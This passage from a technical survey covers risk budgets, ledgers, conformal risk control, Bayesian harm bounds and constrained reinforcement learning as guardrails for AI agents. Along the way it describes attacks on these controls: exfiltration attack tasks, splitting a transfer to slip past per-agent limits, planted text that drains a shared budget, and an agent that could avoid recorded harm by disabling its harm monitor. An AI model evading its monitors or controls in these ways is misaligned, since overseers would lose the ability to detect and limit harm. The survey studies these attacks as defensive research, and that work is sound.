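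SciTrace also carries a risk level from one stage of the research to the next. The level is that of the most severe warning so far, raised by one step when certain kinds of danger occur together. Unlike a budget, it does not add up repeated warnings, so ten minor warnings of the same kind produce the same level as one.

Some harmful combinations need no risk score at all. In Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, a "budget" is the set of places to which a piece of data may still go. Suppose salary data may only appear on the user's screen, while public news may also go out by email. A summary that draws on both may only appear on the screen. For an output $y$ that a tool produces from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the rule is

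$$B(y) = \text{Pass} \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_n)$$

where $\text{Pass}$ is the set of destinations that the tool's description permits for its output. An intersection can only shrink, so no chain of summaries and copies can restore a permission that one of the sources lacked. If the leaked certificate carried such a restriction, the note copied from it would inherit the restriction and the software would block the email.

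On 56 attack tasks with five models, ChainCaps lowered attack success from 25–68% to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96–100% of 26 harmless tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved scripts and shell commands, which can move data without the software detecting it.

ChainCaps needs no probabilities, but it depends just as heavily on people describing the tools and data correctly. In one comparison, it blocked every attack with expert descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27% of attacks, and agents completed only half of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps also cannot limit how much of a permitted activity an agent does, so an agent allowed to email a customer can do so a thousand times.

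### Limits in current agent software

Current agent software offers the caps on steps, running time and spending described earlier. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars together. The software shortens the model's next response to fit the remaining tokens and stops the run when any budget runs out. The model can also request approval, but only an approver chosen by the application can grant or refuse it.

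Permissions are the other common control. However, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a helper agent's own permission setting has no effect if the agent that started it runs in one of several permissive modes. The handbook recommends restricting the helper's list of tools instead.

None of these controls deducts estimated harm from a budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a wider range of mechanisms, including guardrails, quotas, and systems that delay or reverse actions. None of them kept a running account of different kinds of harm across several agents.

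### One budget for many agents

Mohammadi uses a simulated company to show why a separate account for each agent may not be enough. Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of irrecoverable loss in a trading day. When a supplier's price alert prompts all of them to buy at once, every order is within the $50,000 limit, but the total loss averages 2.4 times what the company accepts. With 1,000 agents, it averages 48 times that amount.

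Mohammadi solves this with a shared ledger. Before an order goes out, the software reserves a charge in the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the order if any account would be overdrawn. It confirms the charge when the order goes through and cancels it otherwise. Two agents therefore can't use the same allowance at the same time.

The charge is the 95th percentile of the loss, which is 52% of an order's value in this simulation, while the average loss is 25%. A $20,000 order reserves $10,400, so 24 such orders use nearly all of the company's budget. Their average total loss is $120,000, or 48% of the budget, which matches the simulated result. None of the 300 runs exceeded the budget, but the ledger allowed only 14% of the orders that followed the price alert.

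Charges based on a percentile of loss can miss rare harms. Deleting the server's old files at once has a 2% chance of a loss of 100, so its 95th percentile loss is zero. Archiving and checking first nearly always results in a loss of 1, so its charge is 1. The more dangerous plan would therefore use none of the budget. CVaR ranks the plans correctly, at 40 for deletion and 2.98 for archiving, and a budget of 20 would rule out the deletion.

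Mohammadi guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the budget. Real losses can be higher if someone has described an action wrongly, or if many losses share a cause that the charges don't include.

### Setting, resetting and splitting a budget

Pan and colleagues set their budget from benchmark results, and RATION bases its budget on the request and past behaviour. A company can state a tolerable loss in dollars, but it is hard to say what 20 units of harm in TAS would mean to the owner of a server. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes separate ceilings for the number of irreversible effects, the total extent of possible damage and four other quantities. The surrounding software fixes these ceilings at the start of a session, and the agent can't negotiate them. Mohammadi lets an authorised person approve an action that exceeds the budget, but records that action in a separate account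 so that the exception doesn't create room for further actions.

Resetting the budget too often defeats its purpose, as in the racetrack example, where each new plan received a fresh allowance. If TAS starts every task with 20 units, a user who splits one job into ten requests gets 200. Mohammadi suggests short budget periods to limit bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns.

Never resetting can also block harmless actions. In ChainCaps, restrictions build up in the agent's working context as it reads more data, until the agent can hardly send anything anywhere. Clearing them between tasks reduced wrongly blocked actions in difficult harmless cases from 45% to 20%. Clearing is safe only if no restricted data carries over from one task to the next.

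In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual limits, and the full amount went through. The shared ledger stopped the transfer at $459,000 however finely the attacker split it, because the charge was proportional to the amount.

Under the rules in TAS, an agent uses less of its budget by combining many actions into one. Deleting a hundred files one by one uses a hundred times as much of the budget as deleting the folder that contains them, although the harm is the same. RATION's counts have a similar weakness, since a script that makes a hundred changes may count as one call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that violations inside such a script are invisible unless the software breaks it into separate steps.

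An agent can also split its work by delegating it. Concordat deducts a helper agent's allowance from its parent's, so the two can't spend the same amount twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own allowance by delegating. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that a helper's access should count against the chain of agents that asked for it, but treats the method as an open problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* leaves open whether a helper's violations should count against the main agent at all, because the answer depends on whom the organisation holds responsible.

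A shared budget also gives attackers a new target. Planted text could lead an agent to waste its budget on pointless actions that use up a lot of it, so that the software blocks the user's real work. If many agents share one budget, a single compromised agent could stop all the others. Separate limits for each agent reduce this danger, but they can leave one agent blocked while another has budget left. Someone must also decide which tasks to stop when the shared budget runs out, whether by their value, how risky the agent is, or their order of arrival.

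## Statistical guarantees that a budget will hold

TAS and RATION stop an agent when it reaches a limit, but neither guarantees an upper bound on how often the agent will do real harm. Conformal risk control can give such a guarantee. It uses past actions that people or software have labelled harmful or harmless to decide how cautious a guardrail must be. The guardrail's risk scores don't have to be well calibrated. If they are poor, the method blocks more actions to stay within the budget.

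### Choosing a threshold from past actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed tap or text entry a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

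The threshold comes from $n$ past actions. The label $\ell_i$ is 1 if executing action $i$ would be harmful and 0 if not. The loss counts a harmful action only if its score is low enough for the agent to execute it:

$$L_i(\tau) = \ell_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}$$

The software then chooses the highest threshold whose adjusted average loss stays within the budget $\alpha$:

$$\hat\tau = \sup\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha\right\}$$

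Suppose there are 199 labelled actions and the budget is 5%. The threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions, because $(9+1)/200 = 5\%$. If 25 of the 199 are harmful, the software sorts those 25 by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. Harmless actions don't affect the threshold, but it also blocks any that score above it.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next action, whose label is unknown, so the method assumes that it is harmful and gets through. If the software knew the label, it could choose the highest threshold that lets through at most 10 harmful actions out of all 200, including the new one. The real threshold is never higher than this. If the new action is as likely as any of the others to be one of those 10, the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

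*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future actions, so the true rate for a particular threshold can exceed 5%. With 199 independent calibration cases, the true rate would lie between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets.

Strict budgets need a lot of data. With $n$ labelled cases, the adjusted average can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so 199 cases can't support a budget under 0.5%. A limit of one in a million, like the one in the truck simulation, would need at least 999,999 cases.

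Feng and colleagues tested a 5% budget on 1,075 held-out actions. With a threshold of 0.952, the agent executed 90% of the actions, and harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of the total. In a related test that included the second model's decisions, the agent executed 93.3% of the actions and the harm rate rose to 5.7%, above the budget. The guarantee covers the threshold but not what happens after it blocks an action. Apparently the second model let through some blocked actions, and nearly all of them were harmful.

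### A share of which actions?

CORA's budget limits executed harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. If an agent proposes 100 actions and executes 20, one of them harmful, the formula gives a rate of 1%, although 5% of the executed actions were harmful.

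The difference shows up in the results on 150 tasks designed to provoke harm. The agent executed a harmful action in 4.4% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.6% for the same agent without it. It also executed 80% of the steps with CORA, compared with 44% without it. As a share of executed steps, harm was lower with CORA, at 5.3% compared with 6.4%.

A single budget can also hide a rare but dangerous kind of error. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, point out that untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never set its recipient. If recipients make up 2% of the fields in an agent's tool calls, a 1% limit on bad fields would allow half of the recipients to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold and budget for each type of field, and pool the rarest types, which have too few cases to calibrate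 alone.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable.

Agents break this assumption in several ways. A software update can change what a button does, and a new model may make different mistakes. An attacker can learn which harmful actions get low scores and use only those. Steps from the same run depend on each other, so 1,000 steps from ten runs carry much less information than 1,000 separate cases. The guardrail can also change the population, because a blocked agent may try something it never tried in the calibration runs.

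Feng and colleagues reduce some of these problems by keeping all steps of a task in the same data set and giving more weight to past actions in the apps the agent is using. They do not claim that the weighted version keeps the full guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover the results on the 150 harmful tasks, because people wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data.

The method also assumes that a higher threshold never reduces harm. This can fail if a low threshold blocks a backup but allows the deletion that follows it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, without this assumption, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the budget. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead requires the calibration procedure to be stable, which roughly means that one more case would hardly change the threshold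 it chooses.

### From one action to a whole run

A low risk limit on each action can still allow a high risk over a long run. As the fifty-step example showed, a 1% risk per action becomes a risk of about 39.5% over 50 independent actions. By Boole's inequality, a limit of 0.1% per action would guarantee a risk of at most 5% over the same run, but setting that limit requires at least 999 labelled actions.

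Yu and colleagues instead calibrate their method, CARB, on whole runs. CARB keeps a ledger of five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, and harmful financial, irreversible, social and security events. The loss for a run is 1 if any of these events happens before the guardrail stops the run, and 0 otherwise. Later repairs don't remove an event from the ledger.

To calibrate the threshold, software replays recorded runs and stops each one at the first action whose score exceeds the candidate threshold. It then applies the same formula as CORA, but to runs instead of actions. Raising the threshold never shortens the executed part of a run, so it never lowers the loss. Only whole runs have to be exchangeable, so steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

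G-CARB adds a rule for choosing which earlier records the scorer reads. The rule links records that share identifiers or exact text, and keeps those on a path from a private source to the proposed action. The scorer then adds up fixed weights, which give an ordinary email to an outside address a score of 0.37. The score rises to 0.63 if the scorer also reads an unrelated private file, and to 0.99 if the email carries data from that file. Leaving out unrelated records therefore prevents false alarms.

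Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models. They repeatedly split the runs in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table compares the step-level gate described earlier with a version of CARB that reads as many earlier records as G-CARB would select, but chooses them at random. The researchers built the step-level gate themselves, and it is not CORA.

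| Agent's model | Budget | Step-level gate: harmful steps | Step-level gate: runs with harm | Run-level gate: runs with harm | Run-level gate: runs stopped | Run-level gate: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

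The run-level gate kept harm per run within the budget, which the step-level gate did not, but the models completed far fewer tasks. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with a 5% budget. Qwen3 completed almost none of its tasks with that budget.

G-CARB's selection of records did hardly any better than random selection. At the 5% budget, the two had the same rate of harm, and the share of runs they stopped differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Both usually let the agent finish more tasks than a scorer that read the full history, so the benefit on these runs came from reading fewer records rather than from choosing the right ones.

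Choosing the right records did matter in runs that the researchers constructed to test it. In one set, every harmful run leaked private data, while the harmless runs looked similar but leaked none. All the run-level gates stopped every leak, but the version with random records also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, and the version with the full history stopped one third. G-CARB stopped no harmless runs. When the researchers removed both the identifiers and the exact text that link records, the gate missed every leak. An agent that paraphrases private data could cause the same failure.

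Replaying recorded runs is valid only if the guardrail doesn't affect the agent until it ends the run. TAS and SafePred reject an action and let the agent try again, which creates runs that the recordings don't contain. To calibrate such a guardrail, developers would have to collect new runs with it switched on.

### Guarantees that hold at every moment

CARB's guarantee holds on average over many possible deployments, but a hospital using an AI system cares about its own patients and may want to check the error rate every day. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for this situation. A specialised model answers questions, an automatic verifier checks each answer against fixed rules, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the released answers may fail the check. The model can keep learning during deployment.

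The method tests several thresholds at once by placing imaginary bets that each one is safe. Every threshold $q$ starts with one unit of money. After each answer that $q$ would have released, its money changes by the factor

$$1 - \lambda\,(F - \alpha)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the answer failed the check and 0 if it passed, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a pass multiplies the money by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525.

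If the threshold is unsafe, meaning that at least 5% of its answers fail, the bet doesn't make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning one unit into 600 to at most 1 in 600, however often someone checks the total. The system therefore certifies any threshold whose bet reaches 600 units, and uses the most permissive of these. At these settings, certification would take about 260 passes in a row. Khosravi and Huo adjust $\lambda$ as results come in and use earlier data to give the process a head start.

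With a chosen probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below $\alpha$ plus a margin at all times simultaneously. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers. Unlike CORA's budget, this one excludes withheld answers from the denominator.

The method drops the exchangeability assumption but adds others. The model may change only between rounds, answers with higher risk scores must be more likely to fail, and the safe range of thresholds must not shrink unless the system resets its certificates. The verifier must also check every answer, including those the system withholds. This is easy for a citation or a sum, but checking a withheld action, such as deleting a folder, would mean finding out what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead.

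In tests on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, the method stayed within its limit in all 480 simulated deployments. The limits in the main comparison were 5% to 25%, and the method released 53% of the answers on average. It also stayed within its limit in 16 tests with questions in a deliberately difficult order, but it released no answers in nine of them. The paper's claim that the method releases some answers in every test is therefore wrong for this group.

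### When the tools change

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, look at agents whose search results and tools become less reliable over time. Like CARB, their method calibrates on whole runs. Each step gets a risk score $S_j$, and the score for the run is

$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

The system accepts the run if $S$ is below a calibrated threshold. If the runs are exchangeable, the usual guarantee applies. If conditions have changed, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, and the guarantee becomes

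$$\text{risk} \le \alpha + L\,W$$

Here $W$ is the distance between current runs and the reweighted past runs, and $L$ limits how quickly risk can change with distance. Both have to be estimated. If the chosen distance measure doesn't capture what changed, $W$ will look small while the real risk grows.

The calibration must also leave a safety margin for the limited amount of relevant data:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

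where $m$ is the number of thresholds tried, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of past runs that effectively support the decision. In the main live test, $n_{\text{eff}}$ was about 321 and the budget was 8%. With 100 thresholds and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is about 11%, more than the whole budget, so no threshold could satisfy the theorem. Opoku and Banahene recommend reporting an estimate of the total drift margin as a warning. In a separate test, its median was 0.675, more than eight times the budget.

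In the live test, the measured results were within the budget. After the tools got worse, 5.5% of all runs were failures that the system accepted, compared with 35.5% for a method that judged only the final answer. But the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The test was also very hard, with search failing in 91% of tasks. The agent used fixed tools instead of a commercial language model.

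ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can stop a run early, based on the same betting idea as Conformal Selective Acting. Its theorem limits the chance of a false alarm while risk is acceptable, but not the chance of missing a real danger.

### When the risk model may be wrong

Conformal methods rely on how often harm happened in the past, so they are little help with a danger that nobody has recorded. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the plausibility of each theory in proportion to how well the theory predicted the data.

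Averaging over the theories is risky because the true one may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, but an action is safe enough if even the most worried member considers it so. The method includes only plausible theories, so that absurd ones cannot rule out an action.

In the server example, the agent might have four theories about the old files. The numbers are invented.

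| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 70% | 0.1% |
| A colleague uses a few of them | 20% | 1% |
| A monthly report needs them | 8% | 5% |
| They are the only backup | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 1.87%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would allow the deletion. The cautious method goes down the list and keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those above it. $\alpha$ sets how implausible a theory may be and is not a risk budget. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among the kept theories. At $\alpha = 10\%$, it keeps the first two theories and allows the deletion, because their highest chance of harm is 1%. At 5%, it also keeps the third and rejects the deletion. At 1%, it keeps all four, and the estimated chance of harm rises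 to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main results about this approach. The simpler one assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution. In that case, the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible (Proposition 3.1). After enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance given by the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted chance of harm (Proposition 3.3). The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

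The other result allows observations that depend on each other, as an agent's observations do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plausibility of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value $P(\tau^*)$ (Proposition 4.2). If the user chooses

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

then, with the same probability, the set of plausible theories always contains the true one (Proposition 4.4). The highest chance of harm in the set is therefore at least as high as the true chance, for every action and at every moment (Proposition 4.5):

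$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

where $H = 1$ means that harm occurs, $x$ is the proposed action and its context, $D$ is the data so far, and $I^\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories. If the four theories about the files were equally plausible at the start, a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.25 = 1.25\%$. Of the three settings above, only the one that keeps all four theories qualifies.

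Proposition 4.3 of the paper gives a weaker bound that doesn't require choosing a set of theories. The bound is the largest product of a theory's plausibility and the chance of harm under that theory, divided by $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. For the deletion, the largest product is $0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.012$, and dividing by 0.0125 gives a bound of 96%. With more theories, the bound often exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

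### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simple game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. All 1,024 possible theories about the rewards were equally plausible at the start. A 95% guarantee would therefore need $\alpha$ below about 0.005%.

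When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it kept only the most plausible theories and rejected few actions, and the game often exploded. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was also extremely cautious.

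One comparison guardrail used the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact, but with a risk limit of 10% per action it still allowed many explosions over 25 steps. A Bayesian bound on the risk of single actions therefore also needs a risk budget for the whole run.

The method also depends on the true theory being on the initial list. This is easy to arrange for a game with 1,024 possibilities, but for an agent on the internet, any list of complete theories would be too long to search before every action. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to work with partial theories. They expect neural networks to approximate the calculation, but the bound would then depend on the networks' errors, and an agent could learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

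### Defining the harm to be limited

One objection to all these guarantees is that someone must first define harm. CARB's guarantee covers only events that its ledger records, and nobody has independently checked that ledger for errors. Conformal Selective Acting limits failures as the verifier's rules define them. Bengio and colleagues don't require a written definition, but they do assume a source of data about harm, and they leave building it to future work.

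Their framework can represent some uncertainty about the definition. If "needed files" might mean either files that somebody opened this year or files the company must legally keep, the agent can treat the two readings as separate theories. A cautious guardrail then rejects a deletion that would be harmful on either plausible reading. Bengio has also proposed training models to turn statements in ordinary language into variables with probabilities, since people can't label enough examples of every rule by hand.

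Data about harm can also mislead the agent. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. The two agree while the monitoring works, so data collected during that time can't separate them. If the monitoring fails, the data will favour the theory about records, and an agent that trusts it could avoid recorded harm by disabling the monitor. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and counting interference with the monitor as harm. The agent could then reject the first attempt to tamper, while both theories are still plausible.

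## Constrained optimisation and safe reinforcement learning

Constrained optimisation changes an agent's policy so that the agent takes a safety limit into account when it chooses actions. Safe reinforcement learning does this for agents that learn by trial and error. Conformal and Bayesian guardrails, by contrast, block some of an agent's actions but leave its policy unchanged.

The usual starting point is the CMDP. Among all policies $\pi$, the task is to find the one with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected cost stays within the budget $d$:

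$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, which keeps the sums finite when a task has no fixed end. It also makes late harm count for less, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost of 100 at step 300 counts as only about 5. The server example needs no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ there.

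### Solving the server example

Suppose the server's owner limits expected cost to 1.5. Deleting at once (plan A) has an expected cost of 2, which is too much. Archiving and checking first (plan B) has an expected cost of 1.099 and a value of 8, so an agent that had to pick one plan would pick B and leave part of the budget unused. But a policy can also choose at random. If it picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it uses the whole budget when

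$$2p + 1.099\,(1-p) = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.445$$

The value is then $0.445 \times 10 + 0.555 \times 8 \approx 8.89$. Mixing plan A with asking the owner (plan C) gives at most 8.75, so the best policy runs A about 44.5% of the time and B the rest.

This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. For longer tasks, the unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that linear programming can exactly solve a CMDP with finitely many states and a known model. Neither condition holds for an agent that reads free text and uses the internet.

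The solution satisfies the limit only on average. In 44.5% of runs, the agent follows a plan whose expected cost exceeds the limit. About 0.95% of all runs destroy needed files, compared with 0.1% if the agent always used plan B. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise CMDPs for permitting such rare catastrophes. If the limit of 1.5 applied to every run, only plan C, which has a value of 5, would qualify.

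### Adjusting the price of cost

When the model is unknown or too large for a linear program, most researchers use the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
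3. Update the price with $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

In the server example, suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero with $\eta = 0.5$, and the agent always switches to the best plan at the current multiplier. It starts with plan A, which is 0.5 over the limit, so each round raises the multiplier by 0.25. After nine rounds the multiplier is 2.25, just above the 2.22 at which plan B becomes better. Plan B is 0.401 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.2 and the agent returns to plan A. The agent keeps switching, and over many rounds it uses plan A 44.5% of the time. This is the right mix to meet the limit on average, but each round uses only one of the plans. If training stops in a round that uses plan A, the agent will always delete at once.

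A neural network policy makes the swings in the cost and the Lagrange multiplier worse because it changes gradually. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The multiplier therefore peaks as the cost reaches the limit, and pushes the cost far below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a case in which the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

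Engineers know this pattern from controllers that react only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy, a PID controller, which adds two terms to the accumulated one. With $e_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the excess cost in round $k$, the price becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i + K_D \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

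The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the three terms. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the excess cost shrinks, so the Lagrange multiplier can start to fall before the cost falls to the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit. In the paper's example, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

### Constrained policy optimisation

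Achiam and colleagues tried to prevent violations instead of correcting them afterwards. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), accepts a new policy only if its predicted cost is within budget. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

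The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy $\pi_k$, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. These predictions use the states that the current policy visits, so they are reliable only for policies similar to it. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change.

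Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the budget by only a limited amount:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This allowance can be enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, it is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To bring the allowance down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about five billionths, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next.

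The paper also derives an update that would never break the limit, but its steps are too small to be useful. The practical version is an approximation that treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, then shortens the step until the estimated cost is acceptable (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Safety Gym and the results since

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot (a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The simulator reports reward and cost separately. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the first comparison, despite CPO's stronger theory.

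Newer papers mostly use its successor, Safety Gymnasium, usually with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared 12 methods on nine of its tasks. Their own method adds a correction to the Lagrangian price:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

Here $g$ is the excess cost, $\|\nabla g\|$ measures how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the policy's parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the cost is more sensitive, a smaller correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. The correction is zero once the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

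The table gives the return (total reward per episode) followed by the average cost. In the first two tasks a robot has to move without going too fast, and in the others it has to navigate around hazards. "Lagrangian" and "PID" both build on PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

| Task | Lagrangian | PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
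| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CSPO kept the average cost under the limit of 25 in all nine tasks. Of the five tasks shown here, CPO exceeded the limit in three and the plain Lagrangian method in one, so the simple method still performs well seven years after the first comparison. CSPO's lead is often small, and on the HalfCheetah task its return was 2,008, while PID reached 2,798 within the limit.

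### Making the remaining budget part of the state

An average can be within budget because the agent is careful from some starting positions and reckless from others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, saw this with both CPO and a Lagrangian method on a simulated double pendulum, even though its motion involved no randomness. Their own method aims to keep every run within budget, and it does so by letting the agent see how much budget is left. The remaining budget $z_t$ becomes part of the state and follows the rule

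$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. In the experiments it was 1, so the rule was plain subtraction. Sauté RL also replaces the reward once the budget is overspent:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $n$ is infinite, any chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected reward negative infinity. The best policy therefore never exceeds the budget, provided that some policy can avoid doing so. Unlike in a CMDP, runs that stay under budget can't offset runs that exceed it.

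A computer needs a finite $n$, which brings back a trade-off. Suppose the server example has a budget of 1.5 per run and $n = 200$, the value Sootla and colleagues used for the double pendulum. Plan A scores $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 200 = 5.8$, plan B scores 7.8 and plan C scores 5, so the agent picks B and accepts a 0.1% chance of disaster. It asks the owner only when $n$ is above roughly 3,000. But very large values can also cause problems. In the double pendulum, values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more runs with unusually high costs, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems in training.

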